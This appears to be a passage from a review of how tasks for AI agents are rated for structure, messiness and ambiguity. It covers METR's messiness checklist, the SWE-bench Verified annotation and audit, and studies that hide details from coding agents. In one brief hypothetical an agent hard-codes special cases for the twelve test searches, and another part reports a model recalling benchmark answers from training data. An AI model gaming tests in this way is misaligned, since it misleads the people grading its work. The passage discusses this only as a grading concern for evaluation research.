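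Complexity still matters to an evaluator, because it can affect performance even when structure hardly varies. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks of increasing complexity, which they did with either a dashboard or a chatbot built on a language model. The tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could score accuracy. People using the chatbot reported less mental workload and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as complexity rose. Figliè and colleagues also warn that people with too much freedom can avoid the complexity an experimenter intended. For example, someone choosing between two similarly rated pairs of headphones might flip a coin instead of reading the detailed comparison. An experimenter who wants to control complexity therefore has to keep the rules fairly strict.

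Donald Campbell's 1988 classification of complexity comes closer to describing how structured a task is. *The relationship between internet user type and user performance* (2015) lists his four sources of complexity as several paths to a desired outcome, several desired outcomes, conflicting requirements, and uncertain links between a path and its outcome.

Having several possible paths mostly makes a task larger rather than less structured. A driver can make twenty deliveries in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, but can compare any two routes by distance. Requiring several outcomes also mostly makes a task larger, provided each outcome has its own test. For example, a search page may have to load in under two seconds and return the right products, and each requirement can be tested separately.

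Conflict between goals reduces a task's structure when nobody has said how to trade one goal against another. If a shop asks an engineer to speed up its website and says that each second saved is worth up to $200 a month in server costs, the engineer can work out which changes are worthwhile. Without that figure, part of the success criteria is missing. Uncertainty also doesn't always reduce structure. A backgammon player doesn't know the next roll of the dice but knows the odds exactly, whereas a company entering a new country may not even know the odds. So a rater who finds conflict or uncertainty in a task should also check whether the task supplies a rule for dealing with it.

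Some complexity scores may even fall as tasks become more ill structured. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had language models write 4,238 decision scenarios and scored them on four measures, including versions of Wood's and Campbell's. The combined score correlated strongly with text length (0.86), even after they controlled for whether a scenario was meant to be simple, moderate or complex. A request like "make it better" is ill structured partly because it is so short, but it would probably score near the bottom on such a measure.

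Complexity, like structure, depends on the solver. Chen and colleagues count 15 interacting symbols that a beginner has to handle when solving 3x = 9. Someone who knows algebra has far fewer elements to handle because they remember how such equations work. An evaluator who rates both properties should therefore use the same reference solver for each.

### Kochen's fuzzy sets

Two decades before Jonassen's typology, Manfred Kochen's *Coping with Complexity* (1980) proposed a way to grade a problem's structure one part at a time. It begins with Saul Amarel's description of a problem as three sets: the possible solutions, the properties a solution should have, and the knowledge needed to find one. Kochen's example asks for all pairs of whole numbers x and y for which 3x + 17y = 51, using Euclid's algorithm. The possible solutions are all pairs of whole numbers, the required property is the equation,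 and the necessary knowledge is the algorithm. Any pair either satisfies the equation, as (0, 3) does, or fails to, as with (1, 3).

Kochen proposed letting these sets be fuzzy. A fuzzy set gives each item $x$ a degree of membership $\mu(x)$ between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either includes an item or excludes it. In the set of acceptable loading times for the shop's search page, half a second might have a membership of 1, ten seconds 0, and two seconds 0.6. The 0.6 means that two seconds is acceptable to some extent, not that the shop has a 60% probability of accepting it. A problem is better structured the more precisely someone can specify its sets.

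Kochen added three more attributes: time limits, the information processing required, and emotional and social demands. To illustrate the last two, he described a supermarket shopper who could use a computer to find the cheapest nutritious basket of food. The shopper may not have one, or may not want to calculate what to buy in front of acquaintances.

Kochen then worked through tasks at three levels of complexity. The simple one is a game in which two players each show one or two fingers and the total decides who wins. The middle one is deciding whether to leave a fairly satisfying job for a better-paid one, and the complex one is choosing a new head of department. The job decision shows that the attributes of one task can differ widely in precision. It has exactly two options, but the standard for choosing between them is vague because it combines income with what Kochen calls self-actualization.

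Kochen claims that greater precision does not always help. For the finger game, he thought it best to be as precise as possible about the options, the aim and the knowledge needed. For choosing a head of department, he expected an intermediate degree of precision to work best. If the members describe their ideal candidate in too much detail, nobody will fit and they won't agree, but if the description is too vague, they'll make no progress. Someone who asks an information system about a candidate's managerial skill shouldn't have to accept a test score instead just because that is what the system stores. Benchmark builders who replace a vague standard with a checkable one similarly risk measuring something other than what they meant to measure.

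There is little evidence for the typology. Kochen said it had yet to be tested and that it was too early to claim it needed the mathematics of fuzzy sets. He gave no membership values for his examples and no procedure for obtaining them. An evaluator could estimate some values by asking several people at the shop how acceptable each loading time would be.

He also counted a task as more complex if it was hard to state as a well-defined problem, so his ordering mixes size with structure. His attribute-by-attribute approach is probably more useful to a rater than the ordering.

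### Six dimensions to rate

Apart from size, these schemes and the older definitions suggest six dimensions that an evaluator could rate. In the table below, a higher value means the task has more structure on that dimension. The examples assume the solver has only the materials supplied with the task.

| Dimension | Main source | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting information | Reitman; Jonassen and Hung | The complaints are in an inbox the solver can't open | The request includes the failing searches and all the relevant code |
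| Goal | Reitman; Kochen | "Make it better" | "Searches containing an apostrophe should return matching products" |
| Permitted actions | Simon; Goel | Nobody has said whether the solver may change the database or spend money | The request lists the files the solver may change and sets a budget |
| Success criteria | Simon; Campbell | Reviewers use different standards, or nobody has ranked speed against cost | Twelve tests decide whether the work passes |
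| Feedback | Kwa and colleagues | The first sign of success comes weeks after the work is finished | The solver can run a relevant test after every change |
| Stability of the environment | Wood; Jonassen and Hung | Other people keep rewriting the code during the job | The solver works on a copy that nobody else can change |

The goal is the result someone wants, and the success criteria are the standards for judging whether and how well the solver has achieved it. "Translate this novel into English" states a fairly clear goal, but two good critics may disagree about whether a given translation is good.

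The last row is the most debatable, because a changing environment doesn't necessarily leave anything unstated. Landing a plane in gusty wind, for example, has a clear goal and definite criteria throughout. The row belongs in the table because Simon requires that a solver can accurately predict what its actions will do, which it can't in an unpredictable environment. If the changes follow a published timetable, a rater should give a fairly high value.

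### Can the dimensions vary separately?

Rating a task on six dimensions is useful only if the ratings can differ from one another. The ratings for feedback and success criteria clearly can. A forecast of next year's wheat exports can be checked exactly once the official figure comes out, but the forecaster gets little indication of its accuracy before then. A comedian on stage gets feedback every few seconds, even though people disagree about what makes a good act.

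A task can also have excellent success criteria but poor starting information. A crew searching for a shipwreck may have only a rough idea of where the ship sank, but know that the ship's bell carries its name and would identify the wreck. The kidney committee has good starting information but poor success criteria.

A task can also specify the goal precisely but not the permitted actions, or the reverse. A courier may have to deliver a parcel to an address in Oslo by noon on Friday without the sender having said whether flying it there is acceptable. A painter who may use only four colours on a canvas of a fixed size can still have a completely open goal.

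Psychologists who use simulated systems to study problem solving vary the goal while keeping the system the same. As *Beyond Psychometrics* explains, they can ask people either to explore a system freely and work out what causes what, or to keep its outputs at target values. These two tasks differ in complexity, so an evaluator needs to examine a task's instructions as well as its software environment to rate it.

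The goal and the success criteria are harder to separate. A clear goal can go with disputed criteria, as in the case of the novel, but clear criteria rarely go with an unclear goal, because a solver that knows exactly which test its work has to pass also knows what to aim for, at least for that test. The main exception is a hidden test, where the evaluator has a precise standard but the solver sees only a vague request.

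Examples like these show that the dimensions can differ, but not how often they do. In the scenarios that Doleh and colleagues scored, their versions of Wood's and Campbell's measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A third measure, of how many elements a person has to consider at once, correlated with each at only about 0.3. These figures concern complexity more than structure, and they are hard to generalise. The researchers had asked the models for simple, moderate and complex scenarios, which probably made the first two measures rise together. They also reversed the third measure's scale because the original version gave inflated scores to low-complexity scenarios.

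The six dimensions may well be correlated in real work, since a manager who writes a hasty request is likely to leave out the goal, the budget and the background together. If every task in a suite with a vague goal also lacks feedback, the evaluator can't tell which of the two causes agents to fail. To separate them, the evaluator would need tasks with only one of these problems, such as a version of the slow search page with a two-second target but no way to measure loading time, and another with a timer but no target.

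## How does METR's messiness score work?

METR's messiness score is the best-known scheme for rating tasks set for AI agents. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in March 2025, in the first version of their paper on time horizons, and kept it in the revised version. They needed a way to tell messy tasks from clean ones so they could find out whether agents were improving as quickly on both.

Their method is a checklist of 16 factors, each of which a task either has or lacks. The score is the number of factors present:

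$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{16} f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the task has factor $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score therefore ranges from 0 to 16, and every factor counts equally.

METR picked factors that it expected to capture ways real work might be systematically harder than its own tasks, and to be relevant to how well agents perform. It then rated the 97 software tasks it had taken from HCAST, which take a skilled person from one minute to 30 hours, and the seven tasks in RE-Bench, which are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. METR didn't rate its 66 shortest tasks, which take a person 30 seconds or less (for example, picking the shell script from a list of four file names).

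### The sixteen factors

Kwa and colleagues define the factors in more detail than their names suggest, and several definitions require a task to meet two conditions at once. The names below are slightly plainer than METR's.

Four factors concern scoring. *Unstated scoring* applies if the agent is unsure what to do because the task leaves out some of the constraints on which the agent is scored or hides significant information about the scoring. For example, the agent might have to trade one goal against another without knowing how much each counts. The factor doesn't apply to a question about the number of days in March 2022, even if the scoring isn't explained, because knowing more about it wouldn't change the answer.

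The *implicit requirements* factor applies if an agent could meet the stated conditions and still produce something useless for the obvious purpose. METR's example is a request to train a good small language model. A model could reach the required accuracy but take a minute to produce a single token (a word or part of a word), which would make it nearly worthless. The factor adds to the messiness score only if the scoring program or a human reviewer checks for such failures.

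*Manual scoring* applies if a program can't do all of the scoring, including when a task has a rule that the program doesn't enforce, such as a ban on reverse engineering a piece of software. METR's wording is confusing because two of the three conditions listed under this factor describe automatic scoring, so a rater has to infer that a task earns the point by failing them. *No check provided* applies if the task gives the agent no way to check its answer or score while working, so that checking takes real effort.

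Some factors concern what the agent can't easily replace or undo. *Limited resource* applies if the agent depends on something it can use up and can't easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. Using this resource wisely has to matter more than managing the usual limits on time, tokens and cost. *Hard to reset* applies if the agent would struggle to return everything relevant to success to its starting state. The rater assumes that the agent has done nothing obviously foolish, such as deleting all its files. A task still counts as easy to reset if the agent can undo its earlier actions without having had to plan for this in advance.

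*Irreversible mistakes* has the most precise threshold. The rater imagines a 20th-percentile solver, someone who is better than only about a fifth of people with a background in the subject and knows nothing about this particular task. The factor applies if the rater thinks this person has a more than 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score during the first half of their time on the task. A task can be *hard to reset* without meeting this threshold. For example, a posted letter can't be taken back, but few people would get the address wrong.

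Another four factors concern the world around the agent:

- *Changing environment*: the agent's surroundings change in ways that matter to success even if it does nothing, and this is true for a significant part of the task.
- *Unclear cause and effect*: the agent has difficulty telling whether its own actions produced a result. In one of METR's examples, an agent is speeding up a network of computers that sometimes slows down and fails for reasons the instructions don't mention. In another, recording what a system does changes how it behaves.
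- *Opponents*: other agents or programs actively exploit weaknesses in the agent's behaviour or in what it produces.
- *Real-time coordination*: the agent has to coordinate with other agents or services as events unfold, or manage several live processes at once. Watching over a single training run doesn't count.

Three more factors describe the kind of problem. *Real-life source* applies if the task comes from a real problem or represents a complete piece of real work, provided nobody has deliberately made it smaller and easier. *Information seeking* applies if the agent has to gather information it couldn't be expected to know beforehand, for instance by probing an unfamiliar system. *Novel situation* applies if an unusual constraint or property is a major source of the task's difficulty, and the task would be much easier or more routine without it.

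The last two factors concern changes the agent makes to itself. *Self-modification* covers tasks that require the agent to alter part of itself or the code through which it acts, build itself a new tool, or create data that could be used for these purposes. *Self-improvement* is much more demanding because the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks. Creating training data that helps it with one narrow task counts only as self-modification.

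### Scoring the slow search page

Version B of the search-page job is the request "users say the search page feels slow, make it better". The ratings in the table below assume a competent outside engineer who has only the materials supplied.

| Factor | Present? | Reason, or what the rater would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated scoring | Yes | The shop hasn't ranked speed against server costs or fresh results |
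| Implicit requirements | Guess | Would the reviewer notice a page that is fast because it shows old results? |
| Manual scoring | Yes | A person has to judge whether the page feels better |
| No check provided | Yes | The request comes with no tests and no target time |
| Limited resource | No | Nothing the agent needs is rationed |
| Hard to reset | Guess | Does the agent work on a private copy or on the live shop? |
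| Irreversible mistakes | Guess | The same, and how often do weaker engineers do lasting damage? |
| Changing environment | Guess | Are customers and other engineers using the same system? |
| Unclear cause and effect | Guess | Can the agent time the page under steady traffic? |
| Opponents | No | Nobody is trying to exploit the agent's mistakes |
| Real-time coordination | No | One agent can do the work alone |
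| Real-life source | Yes | This is a typical request, and nobody has simplified it |
| Information seeking | Yes | The agent has to find out what is slow, and for whom |
| Novel situation | No | Slow web pages are common |
| Self-modification | Guess | Does the agent already have a tool for timing pages? |
| Self-improvement | No | Speeding up a page doesn't require a generally better agent |

Five factors are present, five are absent and six depend on a guess, so the score could be anywhere from 5 to 11. METR's labels have no "unknown" option, so a rater might well give a 7 or 8, which would hide how little information the request contains.

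Much of the range depends on whether the agent works on a private copy of the shop or on the live site. On a private copy with steady simulated traffic, the agent can undo anything it does, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The four factors about resetting, irreversible mistakes, change, and cause and effect would then be absent, and the score would be 5 to 7.

On the live site, the environment clearly changes. Cause and effect would probably be unclear too, since the page might speed up only because a sale had ended and fewer people were shopping. That raises the minimum to 7. The agent can restore the old code in minutes but can't bring back customers who shopped elsewhere, so whether it can reset the task depends on what success includes.

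The question about irreversible mistakes is still hard to answer with this information. If an engineer would need two days for the job, the rater has to estimate how likely a fairly weak engineer is to do permanent damage on the first day. A shop with good records might know how often new releases cause trouble, but most of that trouble is temporary. The rater also has to decide what would count as permanently lowering a score that the shop hasn't defined.

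The guess about self-modification comes from a broad definition, under which an agent that writes a ten-line script to time the page has arguably built itself a new tool, though few people would call that self-modification. If the agent's browser already includes a timer, the task doesn't require the script, so the factor is absent.

Version A, the apostrophe bug with its twelve tests, would score 1 or 2. It gets one point for its real-life source, and a strict rater might add another for information seeking because the agent has to read the shop's code. The task would gain two more points, for manual scoring and implicit requirements, if the shop also asked an engineer to confirm that the agent fixed the bug in general and didn't just write special cases for the twelve test searches. The bug and the code would be the same. Because the score depends on the grading as well as the work, a rater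 needs the grader's instructions as well as the solver's.

### How METR's own tasks scored

Two METR contractors and one METR researcher labelled the tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the mean score was 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scored above 8. They estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

Low messiness scores are to be expected because METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and gradable by a program. Such tasks will seldom have manual or unstated scoring. None of the tasks in the study require cooperating or competing with people or other agents. The *opponents* factor can still apply occasionally because it also covers programs that attack the agent's output, and in five of the tasks the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary.

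The top half of the scale is empty in METR's data. Even the lowest estimate for the research paper is above the highest score of any task that METR rated, and version B on the live site might be too. An evaluator who used these results to predict how agents would do on such work would be extrapolating beyond every task in the sample. A difference of two or three points looks small on a scale of 16 but is quite large among tasks that average 3.2.

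Messier tasks also tended to take people longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. This is probably because messiness adds work and longer tasks have more room for complications. Simply comparing how agents do on clean and messy tasks would therefore partly measure the effect of length. METR adjusted for length and still found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Which factors measure structure?

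Only some of the 16 factors concern structure as Simon and the other cognitive scientists used the term. The closest are unstated scoring, implicit requirements and the lack of a provided check. When scoring is unstated or requirements are implicit, the solver doesn't have a complete, definite test of success. When no check is provided, a good test may exist, but the solver can't use it while working.

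Another four factors are partly about structure. Manual scoring often means that nobody could write a mechanical test, but it may just mean that nobody has written one. Information seeking corresponds to missing starting information, although looking something up in a well-organised manual hardly makes a problem ill structured. A changing environment and unclear cause and effect both make it hard for a solver to predict the effects of its actions, and accurate prediction was one of Simon's requirements for a well structured problem.

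The remaining nine factors have little to do with structure. A task can have opponents, a limited number of guesses, and irreversible moves while its rules and winning condition are completely explicit. A task that requires real-time coordination can also be well defined, such as landing aircraft on a published schedule, and so can one that requires an agent to modify itself to meet an exact numerical target. The real-life source factor describes where a task came from, and many real jobs, such as converting a table of measurements to metric units, are well structured.

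Very different tasks can therefore get the same score. A game of chess against a strong program scores 4 because it has an opponent, is hard to reset, allows irreversible mistakes, and gives the player no way to check the result midway. A condolence note to a customer might also score 4 because the task comes from real life, the scoring isn't stated, the scoring is manual, and no check is provided. The two tasks share only the lack of a check, and an evaluator can't tell from the total that the chess game is well structured and the note is ill structured.

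The list also lacks separate factors for the goal and the permitted actions, two of the six dimensions of structure (the others are starting information, success criteria, feedback and stability). Kwa and colleagues begin their description of messy work with tasks that are under-specified or poorly scoped, but no factor directly records whether the goal is clear. A vague goal like "make it better" affects the score mainly through the factors about scoring. There is also no factor for whether the solver knows which actions it may take, such as changing the shop's database or spending its money.

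This isn't necessarily a mistake, because METR set out to measure messiness and never presented the score as a measure of structure. In a note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors says that its tasks differ from real work in that they need little context, are well defined, and are not messy. Listing the last two separately suggests that this author, at least, doesn't equate a low messiness score with a well-defined task. Anyone who uses the score to measure ill-structure is using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

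### Factors chosen because agents might struggle with them

Kwa and colleagues warn that their factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They chose factors partly because they thought these would affect agents' performance, and they expected each one to make tasks harder. They say the score may therefore be more negatively correlated with performance than it should be.

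The reasoning is partly circular. If an evaluator sees an agent fail repeatedly at tasks that provide no feedback, adds "no feedback" to a messiness checklist, and then reports that agents do worse on messy tasks, the finding largely repeats the original observation. Something like this may have happened at METR, whose staff noticed two problems in failed runs, missing feedback and the need to seek out information, and whose checklist has a factor for each. If METR also tests a factor on the runs that suggested it, even a coincidence in those runs can look like confirmation.

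The circularity is only partial, because raters label features of the task, such as whether a check is provided, and don't have to know whether any agent passed it. A factor that METR expected to matter could have turned out not to. Guesses about what agents will find hard are sometimes wrong. In a small experiment, METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents and made it messier. It replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and stopped telling the solver which report held the answer. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50% over about a hundred runs in total. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the instructions gave it, found nothing because the actual name was slightly different, and then guessed. Without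 the name, it searched more broadly and found the report more often.

Both versions of this task would probably get the same messiness score, because both require information seeking and none of the 16 factors covers how well the files are labelled. So the score would not reflect a change that more than doubled the time people needed.

METR also looked only for ways in which real work is harder than its tasks, so the list leaves out ways in which real work is easier. An engineer at the shop can ask the manager what "slow" means, copy a solution from another page, or show a colleague a half-finished fix. Such help would not lower a task's messiness score unless it removed one of the 16 factors. To avoid this bias, an evaluator could start from a description of real jobs, list the features that make the work easier as well as those that make it harder, and finalize the list before seeing any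 agent's results.

The tasks were also chosen with current models in mind. According to a METR author's note on limitations, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Both the checklist and the tasks therefore reflect the weaknesses of models around early 2025. Kwa and colleagues expect the score to predict the performance of much older or much newer models less well. For example, a task that doesn't provide a timer would still be scored as messier than one that does, even if an agent can now easily write its own timing script.

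## How can ambiguity in the instructions be rated or varied on purpose?

An agent can be unsure what its instructions mean for several reasons. A request to make the shop's search page "better" leaves out information because it gives no target. Other requests have two readings. Listing the newest products first could mean sorting them by the date the maker released them or by the date the shop began selling them. Requirements can also conflict. The shop may want every search to check live stock levels and finish in a tenth of a second, when the stock system takes a full second to reply. A request may also omit something the agent can find for itself, such as the name of the database, which appears in the code.

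Any of these is fair unless the score depends on something the agent could not have learned. Suppose a hidden test requires products in order of release date. An agent that sorts by the other date fails, even though that choice was sensible. The same request is fair if the agent can ask the manager, if the grader accepts either order, or if the shop's other pages sort by release date and the agent could have checked them. Conflicting requirements are fair if the grader gives credit for pointing out the conflict. An evaluator may well want tasks like these, because people often give agents vague requests and a wrong guess can waste hours of work.

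The wording of a request therefore can't show on its own whether the task is fair.

### OpenAI's annotation of SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) describes the best-known rating exercise of this kind, in which 93 Python developers checked 1,699 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. Three developers rated each task separately. Each task is built from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on a software project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. Those tests come from the project's own fix.

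The developers rated how underspecified each issue was on a scale from 0 to 3. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, summarise the levels roughly as follows:

- 0: the requirements are clear.
- 1: some details are missing, but an experienced developer can infer a sensible solution.
- 2: the description is vague and has several possible interpretations.
- 3: a meaningful solution is nearly impossible without more information.

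A second scale, also from 0 to 3, recorded whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. One issue shows why OpenAI wanted both scales. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. An agent has to guess whether the behavior is a bug or intended. Even if it guesses correctly, the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent can't read.

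OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings for each task and discarded the task if that rating was 2 or 3 on either scale. At least one developer flagged the issue as underspecified in 38.3% of tasks, and at least one flagged the tests as unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and a few other problems. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longest as possible, and named the result SWE-bench Verified.

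The filter seems to have removed many tasks that were close to impossible. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of this increase is because the new benchmark's tasks are easier overall, but GPT-4o also did better on tasks of similar estimated length.

### How far the developers agreed

Raters agreed only weakly about how clear an issue was. Oliva and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. They report an alpha for clarity of 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. They then tried the scales themselves, with seven software researchers rating 840 issues from a different collection over seven weeks. Alpha for clarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, even though the team met at least weekly to discuss conflicts.

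*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) starts its dataset from the issues on which all three developers agreed about clarity, treating ratings of 0 and 1 as clear and 2 and 3 as underspecified. They agreed on about 1,110 issues and judged only about 61 of those underspecified. OpenAI's filter flagged 38.3% of 1,699 issues, or about 650, so all three developers had judged fewer than one in ten of the flagged issues underspecified. If OpenAI had required a unanimous verdict, it would have flagged about 4% of the issues instead of 38%.

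OpenAI acknowledged that its rule was probably overzealous. The rule makes sense for a filter, because losing a good task does less harm than keeping an impossible one, but it is a poor measure of ambiguity because the worst of several ratings tends to get worse as more people rate the task. Two equally clear issues would get different scores on average if three people rated one and five rated the other. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) reused OpenAI's guidelines for tasks in other programming languages, with two raters per task, and kept about two-thirds of them (1,632 of 2,456), while OpenAI had kept less than a third. Having fewer raters may explain some of this difference, but the tasks also differed and had already passed other checks.

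Raters disagree less about some kinds of instructions than others. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), raters judged whether descriptions of research ideas were complete enough to turn into code, and they agreed on 92% of the real examples.

Linked material is one source of inconsistency in the SWE-bench ratings. Under OpenAI's criteria, developers were supposed to ignore anything behind a link, but *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* found issues they had rated as clear even though a key detail, such as an error message, was available only through a link. A person with a web browser can look up that detail, but the issue is underspecified for an agent that has no browser. An easy fix could be to list what the agent can open on the rating form.

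### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Model developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard test for about eighteen months. Epoch AI was confident that few of its tasks were flawed, estimating 5% to 10%, partly because three people had checked every task.

That estimate was too low. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if every other task was sound. In one flawed task, the issue is a request for a diagram tool to show the types of variables. The tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

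The audit found these flaws in tasks that three developers had already cleared. It used more reviewers and focused on tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed. Such failures are an easy way to direct raters' attention, provided raters still judge the task itself and don't treat failure as proof of a flaw.

Models had also learned some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from Django's later development. Django's code and release notes are public, so they can end up in training data. The model already had the information that was missing from the instructions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

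Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. This time the reviewers included AI agents that could search each project's code, which helped them distinguish gaps in the instructions that the code fills from gaps that can't be filled. The report also has a category for misleading instructions, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. These are arguably worse than vague ones, because an agent that follows them carefully will fail.

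A footnote in the same report shows how hard it is to locate ambiguity. OpenAI used to describe tests that check requirements missing from the instructions as "wide tests", but now calls the same fault "underspecified prompts". Either name is reasonable, since an evaluator can fix the mismatch by adding the requirement to the instructions or removing it from the tests. Rating only the instructions or only the tests would miss the mismatch.

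### What a clarity filter throws away

OpenAI reasonably removed the unclear tasks because it wanted failures to reflect a lack of coding ability. But an agent's score on the remaining benchmark doesn't depend on whether it asks good questions.

An evaluator could reuse the discarded tasks, because OpenAI published the ratings for all 1,699 rated tasks. But the discarded tasks still have their original tests, which accept only one interpretation of the instructions. Using them fairly would require rewriting the tests or finding someone who can answer questions about an issue that may be ten years old. Researchers have mostly started with clear tasks and made them vague instead.

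### Hiding details from software agents

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o write a summary of each that conveyed the general problem but left out important details. On average the summaries preserved only about 18% of the words in the original. They then compared three conditions:

- *Full*: the agent gets the original issue, plus hints from the developers' discussion.
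- *Hidden*: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
- *Interaction*: the agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user. GPT-4o plays the user, who has the original issue and the hints.

All six models did significantly better in Interaction than in Hidden, with relative gains of up to 74%, but significantly worse than in Full. In Interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate in Full, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%. The older open models Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 reached 59% and 54%.

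These percentages measure how well an agent gets and uses missing information once someone has told it that information is missing. To test the separate skill of noticing the gap, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the original issue or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. An agent that guessed would behave correctly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved correctly 74% of the time when the prompt merely allowed questions, and 89% when the prompt stressed that success depended on having all the details. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, whatever the prompt. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly every issue once the prompt encouraged questions, including 95% of the complete issues under one wording.

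All of these models are now old, and the exact figures matter less than the design. The design works because it includes the complete issues as well as the summaries. Llama 3.1 would have looked excellent on summaries alone.

Some questions are unnecessary. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent can work out from the code. Llama 3.1 and Deepseek-v2 asked for file locations in about 30% of issues, compared with 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. An evaluator who counts all questions equally may reward an agent for asking about things it could have found itself. Access to file locations also gives agents in Interaction a slight advantage over those in Full, which didn't receive them.

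### Removing one or two details from long tasks

A summary removes many details at once. For finer control, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for removing one or two chosen details from longer tasks. It sorts details into four groups: a *goal* specifies what to produce, a *constraint* sets a rule or threshold (such as what makes a customer a "top" customer), an *input* identifies the data or tool to use, and *context* covers background such as which team should receive a report.

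A language model first finds the removable details in a task. It scores each one for criticality (would the agent fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent infer it?), using 0, 0.5 or 1 for both, and combines the scores:

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A detail gets 1 if it is essential and impossible to guess, and 0 if the agent can certainly infer it, however essential it is. The second factor, how hard the detail is to guess, is a rough way of excluding information that the agent could find for itself.

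Agents then attempt the shortened task several times, and the results determine its label. If every attempt fails, the missing detail is *outcome-critical*. If some attempts succeed but they end in different states, the task is *divergent*. If they all succeed in the same way, the omission is *benign*. The procedure also discards tasks that have become different tasks but are still clear. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users, which an agent can correctly carry out.

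Pu and colleagues produced 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. The table gives results for two of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. Each score is the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Original tasks | Details removed | Details removed, may ask | Attempts in which it asked |
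|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0% |

The number of missing details also affects performance. Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the MCP-Atlas tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. When it could ask questions, it did better with two missing (80.6%) than with one (73.7%), perhaps because a larger gap is easier to notice.

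The size of these drops is a poor measure of how much damage vague instructions do in ordinary work. Pu and colleagues chose the mix of labels, and half of the MCP-Atlas tasks were ones that agents had already failed without the missing detail. They also chose original tasks that three of the models had solved, so the scores of 100 are partly due to that selection, and new attempts at the same tasks would probably score a little lower. The gain from asking is more informative because both results come from the same shortened tasks.

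Even that comparison is noisy. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-bench Pro, so the chance to ask shouldn't have helped it. Its share of solved tasks barely changed, but its average score for partial progress rose by 7 points. Differences of that size between other models may therefore be noise.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on how the prompt describes the user. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The supervisor's answers raised its average partial score by about 26 points and the executive's by 17. Neither number of questions is right for every situation. Pu and colleagues report the gain per question, which penalises an agent for asking about everything, but an evaluator who wants a single score for asking has to decide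 how much to penalise each interruption and should tell the agent.

### Shorter prompts for office work

Both of those studies use programs to score the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges. It tested models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which require products such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Other professionals then compare the results with a human expert's work, without knowing which is which.

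Patwardhan and colleagues normally give models all the context a task needs in the prompt. They list this as a limitation, since working out what to do is often part of the job. When they ran an additional experiment with less context in the prompts, the models did worse.

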